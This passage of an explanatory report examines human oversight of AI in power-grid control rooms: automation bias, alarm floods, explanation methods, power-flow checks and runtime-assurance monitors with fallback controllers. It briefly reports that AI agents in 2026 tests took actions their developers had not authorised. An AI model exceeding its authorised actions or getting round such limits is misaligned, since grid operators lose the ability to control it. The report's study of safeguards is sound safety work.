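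Operators can also miss failures because other tasks compete for their attention. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had students supervise an automated monitoring system while doing two manual tasks. Students caught about 82% of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only about 33% when it stayed the same. When monitoring was their only task, the difference largely disappeared. An operator who is also answering telephones and writing switching orders may miss errors that a dedicated monitor would catch.

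Operators don't always defer to machines. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the plant to manual. Swissgrid's operators likewise ignored the first version of the Optimizer. The operators in both cases had done the job themselves and trusted their own skill. The next generation may have less reason to trust theirs.

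### Too many alarms

Even an operator who distrusts the automation needs to find the important alarm among the others. Kroposki gives a rate of a thousand alarms an hour for grid control rooms, or one every 3.6 seconds.

Before the July 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, liquid was filling a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. According to Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. Nobody can read, understand and act on alarms at that rate. Operators acknowledge them to stop the noise, and the habit can carry over to quieter periods when they would have time to read them.

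AI tools that condense alarms into a few findings, like the one Kroposki shows, could help a great deal. But they also make new omission errors possible, because an operator who relies on the summary may never look at the alarms it leaves out.

### Do skills really fade?

The evidence from aviation supports only part of Bainbridge's claim about skill. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. Most could still control the aircraft well by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. A grid operator's job consists mostly of this kind of thinking, so the study offers little reassurance that operators will keep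 the skills they need to step in.

Some of the first evidence on whether AI erodes skills comes from doctors. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign patients at random, so differences between the two groups could explain some of the drop. Still, the drop appeared within months, even though the doctors continued to do the physical work themselves.

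Nordic grid operators used to activate one type of balancing reserve mainly by telephone, and Svensson describes how they are automating this. Operators who make those calls every day learn which plants respond slowly and what errors to expect from them, but once they supervise software instead, they may need to find bugs and understand algorithms. Svensson concludes that operators will need regular training in manual operation and more knowledge of IT.

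Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. Nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also found it odd to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover. Operators of the most reliable automation may need the most training, since they get the least practice on the job.

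Training can also address trust directly. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), some students experienced failures of a diagnostic aid while learning to use it in a simulated process plant. They later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been told it could fail, but still not completely. In *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024), Hollnagel and Dekker caution that training, procedures and better design can themselves make a problem worse. For example, a new procedure for checking AI advice adds to the workload that makes people skip checks.

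### How many faults would an operator stop?

An operator has to succeed at every step to stop a fault. Suppose they notice a fault with probability 0.7, judge it correctly with probability 0.8 once they have noticed it, and then act in time with probability 0.9. The chance that they stop it is

$$0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.504$$

In the original example, about half of all faults get through, although the operator does each step fairly well. If the operator noticed only 45% of faults, like the pilots with unannounced failures, they would stop about 32%. Improving the weakest step helps most. If the operator in the original example noticed 90% of faults, they would stop about 65%, but if they instead always acted in time, they would stop only 56%.

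If one operator misses a fault 49.6% of the time, adding a second with the same abilities would raise the chance of catching it from about 50% to about 75% if the two failed independently, because both would miss it 0.496 × 0.496, or about 25%, of the time. But two people who look at the same display and trust the same software won't fail independently, and experiments with crews suggest that the real gain may be much smaller.

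Operators can fail to step in because they wait for more information. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), written with grid, railway and air-traffic operators, uses the term "last time to decide" for the latest moment an operator can decide and still complete the action before the deadline.

### Why approval becomes a habit

When a recommendation system is very reliable, most of an operator's objections will be wrong. Suppose a system makes 100,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and the operator rejects 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. The operator will then make 90 correct objections and 4,995 mistaken ones.

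| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 90 |
| Right recommendations | 94,905 | 4,995 |

The operator rejects 5,085 recommendations, but only 90 of these rejections, about 1.8%, are justified. The share is this low even though the operator is good at spotting errors, because there are 999 right recommendations for every wrong one.

An operator who approved every recommendation would be right 99.9% of the time, while the careful operator is right about 95% of the time. A company that judges its operators by accuracy would therefore prefer the one who never checks. The careful operator will probably also reject less often if colleagues review each rejection and find no fault with the software 98 times out of 100. At 20 recommendations a shift, a wrong one appears only about once in 50 shifts, so the operator rarely sees why checking matters.

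But the two types of error rarely cost the same. Let $L$ be the loss from accepting a wrong recommendation and $K$ the cost of rejecting a right one. In this example, the operator's review avoids a loss of $90L$ at a cost of $4{,}995K$, leaving aside the operator's time. It is worthwhile compared with accepting everything if

$$\frac{L}{K} > \frac{4{,}995}{90} \approx 55.5$$

If a wrong recommendation is so costly that $L$ exceeds about 9,490 times $K$, the ten that the operator still accepts outweigh the benefit of all the right ones, and it would be better not to use the system. The table below gives the total cost of each policy in multiples of $K$.

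| Loss from one wrong recommendation | Accept everything | Review | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10K$ | **1,000** | 5,095 | 99,900 |
| $1{,}000K$ | 100,000 | **14,995** | 99,900 |
| $20{,}000K$ | 2,000,000 | 204,995 | **99,900** |

A switching plan for the next day probably belongs in the middle row. If an operator rejects a good plan, the company pays for some extra redispatch, but a bad plan could cause a blackout. So a review can be well worth having even if 98% of its objections are wrong.

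In an emergency, rejecting a correct action does much more harm than usual. If the software correctly recommends disconnecting a district to save the rest of the grid, refusing may cause the grid to collapse. $L$ and $K$ are then of similar size, and an operator who rejects 5% of correct actions does far more harm than good, though the same habits could make that operator valuable in planning.

### False assurance and misplaced blame

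NERC's white paper on AI warns that a human may be in the loop "in name only". An operator who approves every recommendation satisfies a rule that requires human approval, but the grid is no safer than if the software acted alone. It may be less safe if the company relaxed other precautions because a person was supposed to be checking.

Ben Green makes a broader version of this criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms and found that they depend on abilities people mostly lack. He argues that the requirement gives false assurance, lets governments adopt flawed software they might otherwise have rejected, and shifts responsibility from the organisations that chose the software to the people who use it. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm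 at all, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before relying on that oversight. His examples come from courts, welfare offices and similar settings, where people often dispute whether a decision is correct, but grid operators can check many recommendations against a power-flow simulation if they have time.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator after an accident to the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, even though the operator had limited control over how the technology behaved. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it was shut, because the light showed only that the valve had received the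 command to close. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically. Their override made the accident much worse, but "operator error" is a poor explanation by itself, because the display was misleading and their training had taught them to worry about having too much water in the system.

Defenders of human oversight reply that these failures result from poor preparation, and they are partly right. The Spanish and French operators who responded within minutes to the oscillations in April 2025 had a protocol ready. In the experiments above, people caught more errors when they had no competing tasks, had seen the automation fail during training or had to account for their accuracy. Employers can arrange all of these. EU law similarly requires that people overseeing high-risk AI be made aware of automation bias, though awareness alone is probably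 the weakest remedy. Making the automation's activity visible may also help, although Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, could not replicate the benefit for automation that carried out whole procedures.

The reply is convincing only for a company that has done this work, and Green's demand for evidence is a fair way to check whether it has. The company could plant wrong recommendations in simulator exercises and count how many its operators catch. Bainbridge warned that artificial failures would make operators stop trusting the system, so the company shouldn't plant errors in live operation. The test also needs to be reasonably large, because if operators catch 45 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. The rate will probably be lower on an ordinary night shift, because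 people in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

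## Do explanations help operators decide when to override?

An operator who doubts a recommendation needs a way to check it. This could be an explanation of how the software arrived at the recommendation or a calculation of what the recommended action would do to the grid. Researchers have proposed many kinds of explanation, but few trials have measured how often any of them helps a person reject bad advice, and almost none of those trials took place in a control room.

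### What could the screen show?

Suppose a program that monitors two transmission lines has learned from simulated cases to warn of danger only when line A is heavily loaded and line B is out of service. Both conditions now hold, so it issues a warning.

If the program is a decision tree, the operator can read its rule directly as a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is B out?" and then "Is A above 90% of its limit?", that leads to a verdict. Engineers have trained trees on simulated faults since the 1980s to classify a grid's state as secure or insecure. A tree with ten levels of questions can have 1,024 endings, but the operator has to follow at most ten questions to see what led to the warning. The tree doesn't show why the threshold is 90% rather than 95%, and it can't account for anything its designers left out. It may also be less accurate than a larger model, although Cynthia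 Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that this loss is often small or absent.

A neural network contains no readable rule, so engineers have to use a separate method to explain its output afterwards, which is called post-hoc explanation. One such method, feature attribution, gives each input a share of the credit for the output, for example 50% to component A's loading and 50% to component B's outage.

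A counterfactual explanation instead gives a small change to the inputs that would have changed the output. Here, there would have been no warning if A had carried 60 MW less or if B had been in service. This is closer to what an operator needs because it suggests a remedy. But the method searches for changes that alter the model's output, and these may be impossible or may not make the grid safer. A lower reading on A would clear the warning whether the power had moved to a line with spare capacity or someone had recalibrated the meter.

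A language model can turn any of these results into a short paragraph that is easier to read, but the paragraph may omit a condition the result depends on or give a false reason for the result.

A simulation of the proposed action shows how heavily each line would be loaded if the operator accepted it, alongside the results of doing nothing or using another remedy. It doesn't show why the software recommended the action, and it covers only the equipment in the grid model.

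### Dividing the credit between two lines

The best-known form of feature attribution uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains of cooperation among the members of a group. The method switches the inputs from a baseline to their current values one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much the output changes at each step. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders:

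$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when the inputs in $S$ have tonight's values and the rest have baseline values. The output is 1 for a warning and 0 for no warning. The table gives the outputs for two baselines: a normal grid, and a grid where B is already out but A is lightly loaded.

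| Inputs set to tonight's values | Output from a normal baseline | Output from a baseline with B out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

From the normal baseline, the output rises from 0 to 1 when the second input changes. A and B are each second in one of the two orders, so each gets half the credit. From the baseline where B is already out, changing A raises the output in both orders, so A gets all the credit.

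Both answers are correct for the same model and the same warning, but an operator could easily misread either. An operator might take A's half of the credit to mean that relieving A removes half the danger, when it would clear the warning completely. Returning B to service would also clear it, even in the second version, where B's credit is zero. If a crew has taken B apart and can't return it tonight, the second version is more useful, since A is the only one the operator can change. If the crew could stop work and reconnect B within the hour, the same display would hide a good remedy. The operator can't tell which case applies without seeing the baseline next to the numbers.

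The Shapley calculation can also include grid conditions that might never occur. When B opened, some of its power moved to A, so A may be heavily loaded because B is out. Yet the calculation from a normal baseline includes a case where A has tonight's loading and B is in service. Shapley values describe how the model responds to its inputs, not how the grid behaves. If A's meter reads too high and causes a false warning, they will divide the credit for that warning just as they would for a correct one.

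The number of combinations also doubles with each added input and exceeds a billion at 30 inputs, so software usually estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

### What have trials in control rooms measured?

GridOptions, TenneT's tool for relieving congestion, is the closest thing to a field test of this question. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a survey, calls it the first decision-support tool for network switching in real control rooms, but also mentions a 1990 package that included network switching in a large utility's energy management system.

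GridOptions shows operators evidence for and against several options instead of explaining its optimiser. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach "Evaluative AI". The hope is that operators who have to compare options will neither follow the software blindly nor ignore it.

The trial with TenneT's eight senior operators doesn't test whether explanations help operators decide when to override, because the tool never gave them poor advice. Viebahn and colleagues led each operator through 11 small tasks. Success averaged 90 out of 100, and trust averaged 69. The usability score of 92 and the workload score of zero came from only three operators, two of whom the researchers had chosen because they did best on the tasks. These figures show that the operators could use the tool and didn't mind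 doing so.

The recordings do show how experience changes checking. Operators sometimes skipped the last step, the substation drawing, because they already knew the switching actions.

TenneT's design encourages such familiarity. The developers had planned to generate new strategies every day, but operators have to understand a strategy thoroughly before they can use it, and a new set each evening risked overloading them. According to *GridOptions tool*, the first deployed version instead uses a fixed shortlist, which the developers update perhaps once a month after going through the new strategies with operators. Operators therefore get explanations at a time when they can ask questions. But a familiar strategy can be wrong on an unusual day, and familiarity also led operators to skip a step.

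Leyli-abadi and colleagues say GridOptions still lacks a measure of its own uncertainty or reliability and a way for operators to enter their own remedy and compare it with the tool's. The missing comparison matters for override because an operator who rejects every strategy on the list needs to know whether their own remedy is any better.

Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) developed a way to test a neural network that recommends remedies for possible equipment failures, described in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*. They recorded the operator's heartbeat as a sign of mental effort, timed each decision, and used questionnaires to measure trust and workload. Because several remedies may work equally well, they also scored the result by adding up how far the grid remained outside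 its limits. This is a better measure than agreement with the software, which would count accepting a wrong recommendation as a success. But the pilot had only one participant, so it demonstrates the method and can't support general conclusions about operators.

A much larger experiment used a simulated formaldehyde plant. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, divided 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups of 23:

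| Group | Unimportant alarms filtered out | Procedures on screen | AI support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Comparing groups 3 and 4 isolates the effect of the AI. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), which describes the same simulator, reports that the AI's panel showed the root cause of a predicted failure and a shortened procedure to follow, even before the alarm sounded. In the hardest scenario, participants faced a flood of alarms and had to spend 18 minutes keeping the reactor from overheating until a field operator could repair the cooling.

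*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024), by members of the same team, reported that the AI support could improve performance and reduce mental workload, but that situational awareness might fall when people depended on its guidance. This agrees with the older experiments on automation. The study is weak evidence about explanations because the panel showed a cause and an instruction together, so participants could follow the instruction without reading the cause. In the scenarios, the plant's equipment failed but the advice was not altered, so they tested whether support helps people handle a fault, not whether people notice when the support is wrong.

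### Do explanations reduce wrong acceptance?

The only trials with wrong advice come from outside the control room. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports a pilot study in which people without special training made peer-to-peer lending decisions with advice from an AI. They followed wrong advice 62.0% of the time with no explanation, 62.5% with an explanation based on the model's inputs, and 70.9% when the display showed the predicted outcome of each choice. The participants varied widely (the standard deviations were between 22 and 26 percentage points), so the increase with predicted outcomes may be partly chance, but there was no sign that either explanation helped.

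*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether or not it was right, in tasks that included judging reviews and answering law-school admission questions. This raises accuracy in the many cases where the AI is right and lowers it in the few where a person could have corrected the AI.

Readable models don't solve this by themselves either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which about 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Those who could see how a small model worked were better at predicting its output. But people who could see inside a model were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at. This problem may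 be worse in a control room, where screens show more information than a property listing does.

The best evidence that explanations help comes from maze experiments. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes experiments in which people solved mazes with help from an AI that sometimes proposed a route through a wall. One comparison, with 286 participants, included a display that highlighted the route in blue where it crossed a wall. People relied less on wrong advice when the explanation made the error more obvious, and the researchers conclude that people won't follow an AI that they know is wrong. This part of the work was exploratory, with no preregistered hypotheses. In a real control room, nobody can mark the AI's mistakes in advance.

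The maze result suggests why the other explanations failed. An explanation helps if checking it takes less effort than redoing the task, and if it makes a wrong recommendation look different from a right one. A list of Shapley values usually fails the second condition, because it has the same form whether the recommendation is right or wrong. A decision tree meets that condition if the operator can see that one of its answers is false, such as "B is out" when B is in service. A simulation showing an overload on a neighbouring line meets it easily.

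People also check advice more when the display makes them think first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that do this, such as asking people to decide before seeing the AI's decision. These designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did, but participants rated the most effective ones worst. This is a problem for studies that judge a tool by its users' satisfaction. The users behind TenneT's high usability score could, in principle, also have accepted wrong advice often.

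### Can a system warn that it is about to fail?

Operators can't study every recommendation closely, so it would help if the software signalled the ones it was likely to get wrong. The French grid operator RTE and its partners tested this idea in 2021 as part of a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports the rules and results.

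The competition had 100 participants. Their programs, called agents, ran a simulated grid in five-minute steps by switching lines, rearranging substations and adjusting power plants. An opponent program disconnected a line about once a day. Each scenario lasted a week, and the agent failed if any demand went unmet. An agent could also send an alarm to warn an imaginary operator of coming trouble in one of three areas of the grid.

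To stop agents from sending alarms constantly, the organisers gave each agent an attention budget of at most 3 points. Each alarm used 1 point, and the budget recovered at 1.5 points a day. An agent with a full budget could therefore send three alarms in a row, but then had to wait about 16 hours to send another.

An alarm counted if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure, and 35 minutes was ideal. Later than that range, an operator would have no time to study the problem, and earlier, the alarm would be too vague. An agent that completed the week got an alarm score of 100, and one that failed without a valid alarm got −200. For a valid alarm $m$ minutes before a failure, the published scores fit

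$$100 \times \left(1 - \left(\frac{35-m}{25}\right)^2\right) \times F$$

where $F$ is 1 if the alarm named the right area and about 0.67 if it didn't. (The formula printed in the paper has no square, but it doesn't reproduce the paper's own results.) An alarm 20 minutes ahead that named the wrong area thus scored about 43. The alarm score made up 30% of the total and the cost of operating the grid the other 70%.

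| Result | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks completed | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Failures with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Failures where the best alarm was too late | 3 | 3 |
| Failures where the best alarm was too early | 0 | 1 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Alarm score | 51.94 | 31.17 |
| Operating score | 59.80 | 54.69 |
| Total score | 57.45 | 47.63 |

The timing was much better than chance. The winner sent alarms on at most about two days in three, so a randomly timed alarm would rarely have fallen within a particular 50-minute period. All six late alarms came 10 minutes before the failure, often just after the opponent had disconnected an important line.

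The alarms were poor at indicating location. Only one of the nine valid alarms had a score that fit the right area, while picking one of three areas at random would have been right about three times. The sample is tiny, but an operator who trusted these alarms would have looked in the wrong place most of the time.

At 0.63 alarms a day over about 130 simulated days, the winning agent sent around 80 alarms. Five of its failures had a valid alarm, so an operator would also have answered about 16 alarms for each failure caught, though some of the other alarms may have signalled real dangers that the agent then dealt with.

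The winning agent searched for sequences of up to four actions, simulated the best ones, and raised an alarm only when none of them removed the overload. The runner-up decided when to raise an alarm using rules about overloads and disconnected lines, together with a learned model of when an alarm would be appropriate. It used up its budget faster and in one scenario sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the grid failed.

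Marot and colleagues then ran an experiment that suggests this problem gets harder as agents improve. They tested a simple alarm rule, based on overloads after a line outage, with two agents over 24 month-long scenarios. The rule gave a successful alarm in 14 scenarios with an agent that never did anything, but in only 10 with an expert agent that acted to fix problems. A better rule, which also simulated the loss of further lines, raised the figures to 21 and 13. An overload is a good sign of failure when the agent does nothing, but when the agent can fix most overloads, its remaining failures have less obvious causes, and the rule wastes its budget on problems that the agent would have solved.

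The researchers concluded that the agents weren't yet trustworthy enough. The study included no human operators, and its attention budget was a modelling choice rather than a measurement, so the results don't show whether a person would have used the warnings well.

The series continued in 2022 and 2023 with competitions about future energy sources and carbon neutrality (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*). In a 2023 challenge with the Paris region, RTE again asked agents for warnings, this time naming in advance the lines whose loss they probably couldn't handle. Such a warning is more useful than one that gives a region and a rough time, because an operator can simulate the loss of the named line and see whether the concern is justified.

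### Should operators check the action instead of the model?

An operator has to decide whether an action will leave the grid in a safe state. A power-flow calculation checks this directly, and it works the same way whether the suggestion came from a neural network, an optimiser or a colleague. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, by Marot, Rozier and colleagues, reports that operators already mostly look for remedies by hand and then validate their choice in a simulation tool.

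A small example shows what the calculation adds. Suppose 550 MW flows from north to south along two routes. Power divides between them in inverse proportion to their impedances $x_1$ and $x_2$, so with a total flow of $P$,

$$P_1 = P\,\frac{x_2}{x_1+x_2}, \qquad P_2 = P\,\frac{x_1}{x_1+x_2}$$

Two parallel routes carry a total of 550 MW. Route 1 has an impedance of 1 and a limit of 350 MW, and route 2 has an impedance of 2 and a limit of 250 MW. Route 1 therefore carries 367 MW, which exceeds its limit. The software recommends a switching action that raises route 1's impedance to 2. An explanation that cites the overload on route 1 would be true, but it would omit that each route would then carry 275 MW, which overloads route 2. A milder action that raises route 1's impedance to 1.5 would put 314 MW on route 1 and 236 MW on route 2, both within their limits.

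Several tools already include such a check. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) demonstrates software that ranks possible switching actions in less than a second, and the operator tests them in a load-flow simulation before choosing. GridOptions searches with a fast approximation that ignores voltage, then recalculates the 20 to 30 selected strategies with the full alternating-current equations, in the same commercial program that TenneT uses for its operations. The second calculation can expose errors from the approximation.

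In the lending study, showing predicted outcomes was associated with more wrong acceptances, which is a reason for caution about showing them to operators. However, those predictions came from the same AI that made the recommendations. If a model overestimates how well a loan will turn out, it will both recommend the loan and predict a good outcome, so the prediction can make a reviewer more confident without providing new evidence. A power-flow program that someone else wrote and tested can produce results that contradict the recommendation. That protection is lost if the recommender produces its own simulation results, or if operators start to treat a simulation that shows no problems as an approval.

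Nobody seems to have run a trial in which grid operators receive some wrong recommendations, half with an explanation of the model and half with an independent power-flow result. The case for the power-flow check therefore depends on the physics, operators' existing practice and the maze experiments, but it is still stronger than the case for feature attribution. National security agencies also doubt that explanation tools are enough for operational technology.

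Explanations are still useful for questions the check can't answer. Engineers can use them to discover that a model depends heavily on an irrelevant input, and fix the model before anyone relies on it.

### When does a power-flow check fail?

The check fails if its input data are wrong. In the example, suppose the forecast is 550 MW but the real flow is 600 MW. The milder action then puts 343 MW on route 1 and 257 MW on route 2, which overloads route 2 even though the action passed the check. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* describes how mismatches between forecasts and real conditions leave TenneT's operators searching for remedies under pressure. GridOptions has the same weakness, because the strategies and the alternating-current check use the same forecast. Its developers say that such data are usually flawed, and they propose re-evaluating strategies with a snapshot of real measurements.

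Feature attribution can help operators decide when to override. If it attributes a recommendation mostly to one meter, the operator knows which reading to confirm by telephone. Checking the recommendation with a power-flow program would not catch a false reading if the program received the same reading, because it would reproduce the error.

The check also fails if the grid model leaves out something important. German grid operators worked with researchers on an optimiser that combines switching with redispatch, and they evaluated it on real data from 71 past days. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) notes that components in the data don't always correspond exactly to real equipment, and that the model omits some operational constraints. Partly for this reason, the researchers didn't compare the optimiser's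 actions with those the operators had taken. Operators also said that some proposed actions might not be worth the effort of coordinating with power plant staff, and a power-flow result doesn't include that effort.

Some omissions are much more dangerous. For example, an independent check using AEMO's models of South Australia would have missed the wind turbines' voltage-dip limits. An ordinary power-flow calculation also shows only the state in which the grid settles, not the seconds before, when generators may swing against each other or protection may trip them. Engineers can simulate those seconds, but that requires more detailed models and more computing time.

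A correct calculation may still finish too late. Suppose a tool offers 25 strategies for each hour of the next day, on a grid where any one of 500 pieces of equipment might fail. Checking every case, including the one where nothing fails, takes 25 × 24 × 501, or 300,600 calculations. At a hundredth of a second each, that is about 50 minutes. TenneT's operators can accept a wait of about an hour the evening before, but not during an emergency.

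US control rooms must assess the grid's condition, including the effect of possible failures, every 30 minutes, according to PNNL's *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (2024). An operator who relies on the latest scheduled study may therefore be using results from before a line was lost. A grid can also collapse between studies, as the final collapse in Spain took less than 90 seconds.

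In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) draw on sessions in TenneT's control room. They observe that forecasts become more certain as an event approaches, while the time to act on them shrinks. Operators therefore have the least time to run a check when the data for it are best. For real-time use, the researchers propose that the operator limit the calculation to one region and less than five minutes, and ask for a single plan. The check is then faster partly because it ignores the rest of the grid, where the action might cause a new overload.

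For faster decisions, people have to do most of the checking beforehand. GridOptions' fixed shortlist partly works this way. Developers and operators study the strategies without time pressure, and each evening the software only recalculates how those strategies would perform the next day. An operator who needs one quickly already understands the switching and only has to confirm that the grid still resembles the one in the calculation.

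## How is a system built so that it can be overridden safely?

Turning off a controller that is running grid equipment changes the grid, unlike ignoring bad advice on a screen, so something else has to take over the controller's job. Suppose a learned controller has set generators and shunt reactors to hold up the voltage during the evening peak, and an operator stops it at nine o'clock. If the settings stay the same, they become wrong over the next few hours as demand falls overnight and lightly loaded lines push the voltage up. If the equipment returns to its default settings instead, the voltage may jump at once.

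Calls for an off switch tend not to specify what should take control once the automated system is off. Gartner's *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026) predicts that such a shutdown will happen by 2028 and calls for a "kill-switch" that only authorised operators can use. Gartner sells advice on such risks and gives no probability or method for its forecast. In one of its examples, a badly configured model mistakes ordinary demand for instability and cuts off whole regions. A kill switch would stop the model from disconnecting more customers, but it wouldn't reconnect anyone. If the model had also been balancing generation and demand, that would stop too, and Gartner doesn't specify what should take over. It also recommends a way to roll back changes to the AI, which would restore the model's earlier configuration but not the grid's previous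 state.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes a widely used design called the Simplex architecture. A complex controller runs the system as long as the system stays in a state that a simpler, verified controller could handle. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the system leaves that safe region. Crenshaw's 2008 thesis, which Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

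*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight-control software is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. A second controller is based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft in conditions where the second one could take over and keep it stable.

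Like a power-flow check, the monitor works without information about why the complex controller chose an action. Sha points out that it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct, but carrying it out is still safe if the system will be within its stability margin afterwards.

Engineers call the general approach runtime assurance. An independent monitor checks a controller's actions during operation and hands control to a fallback when a safety limit is at risk. The monitor is still needed when a system has been tested beforehand. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that neither good design nor testing nor formal verification can guarantee by itself that a system with learned parts will behave only in ways its designers anticipated.

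An aircraft's fallback can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a ground-collision avoidance system whose fallback is a preset manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. Grids have no single manoeuvre like this, and even load shedding can make things worse, as it did in Spain in April 2025.

### What may the AI command?

Engineers can start by limiting the commands that reach the equipment. For example, they might let a voltage controller choose generator settings between 0.97 and 1.03 per unit (1 per unit is the nominal voltage), change them by at most 0.005 a minute, and adjust no more than four devices at once. They would give it no access to relay settings. The four-device limit would have stopped the simulated agent from using 16 or 17 tap-changer actions at once, as it often did.

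In tests during 2026, AI agents did things their developers had not authorised, so engineers must enforce the limits on an agent's actions in equipment or software that the agent can't change.

External limits also help when equipment comes from many manufacturers, because an operator can limit a device's output without knowing how its software works. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) points out that grid operators may be unable to verify every new controller individually, and that manufacturers may not want to share how their controllers work. The problem is worst in local distribution grids, which have thousands of small, varied devices.

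A series of permitted commands can put the grid in a dangerous state, and a command that is harmless before a line trips may be harmful afterward. A monitor therefore has to check the state of the grid as well as the commands.

### When must control pass to the fallback?

The monitor has to switch early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose the voltage limit is $V_{max}$, the voltage can rise by at most $r$ per second, and the fallback needs $T$ seconds to stop the rise. The highest safe voltage for switching is then

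$$V_{switch} = V_{max} - rT$$

If the voltage limit is 1.05 per unit, the voltage can rise by up to 0.002 per unit each second, and the fallback needs 6 seconds to take effect, control must pass to the fallback when the voltage reaches 1.05 − 0.002 × 6 = 1.038 per unit. This assumes that the voltage rises at the full rate for all 6 seconds.

The table shows what happens if engineers set the switch at 1.038 but the voltage rises at a different rate.

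| Actual rise per second | Peak voltage | Correct switching point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.044 | 1.044 |
| 0.002 | 1.050 | 1.038 |
| 0.003 | 1.056 | 1.032 |
| 0.004 | 1.062 | 1.026 |

If the voltage rises twice as fast as the engineers assumed, it passes the limit after three seconds, when the fallback is only half finished. By the time the voltage peaks at 1.062, overvoltage protection may have started to disconnect power plants. If the voltage rises more slowly than the engineers assumed, the grid is safe, but the monitor takes control away from the AI too early.

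The rate of voltage rise is hard to estimate because voltage rises fastest in the rare events the monitor is designed for. A rate measured in Spain on an ordinary day would probably have been much too low for the cascade of April 2025.

Delays and measurement errors reduce the margin further. If readings arrive $d$ seconds late and may be wrong by $e$, the rule becomes

$$V_{switch} = V_{max} - r(T + d) - e$$

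With a delay of 4 seconds and an error of 0.002, the switching point falls to 1.028. If data arrived only every five minutes, as in the Jiangsu prototype, it could fall to 0.436, far below any normal voltage, so the monitor would need its own, faster measurements.

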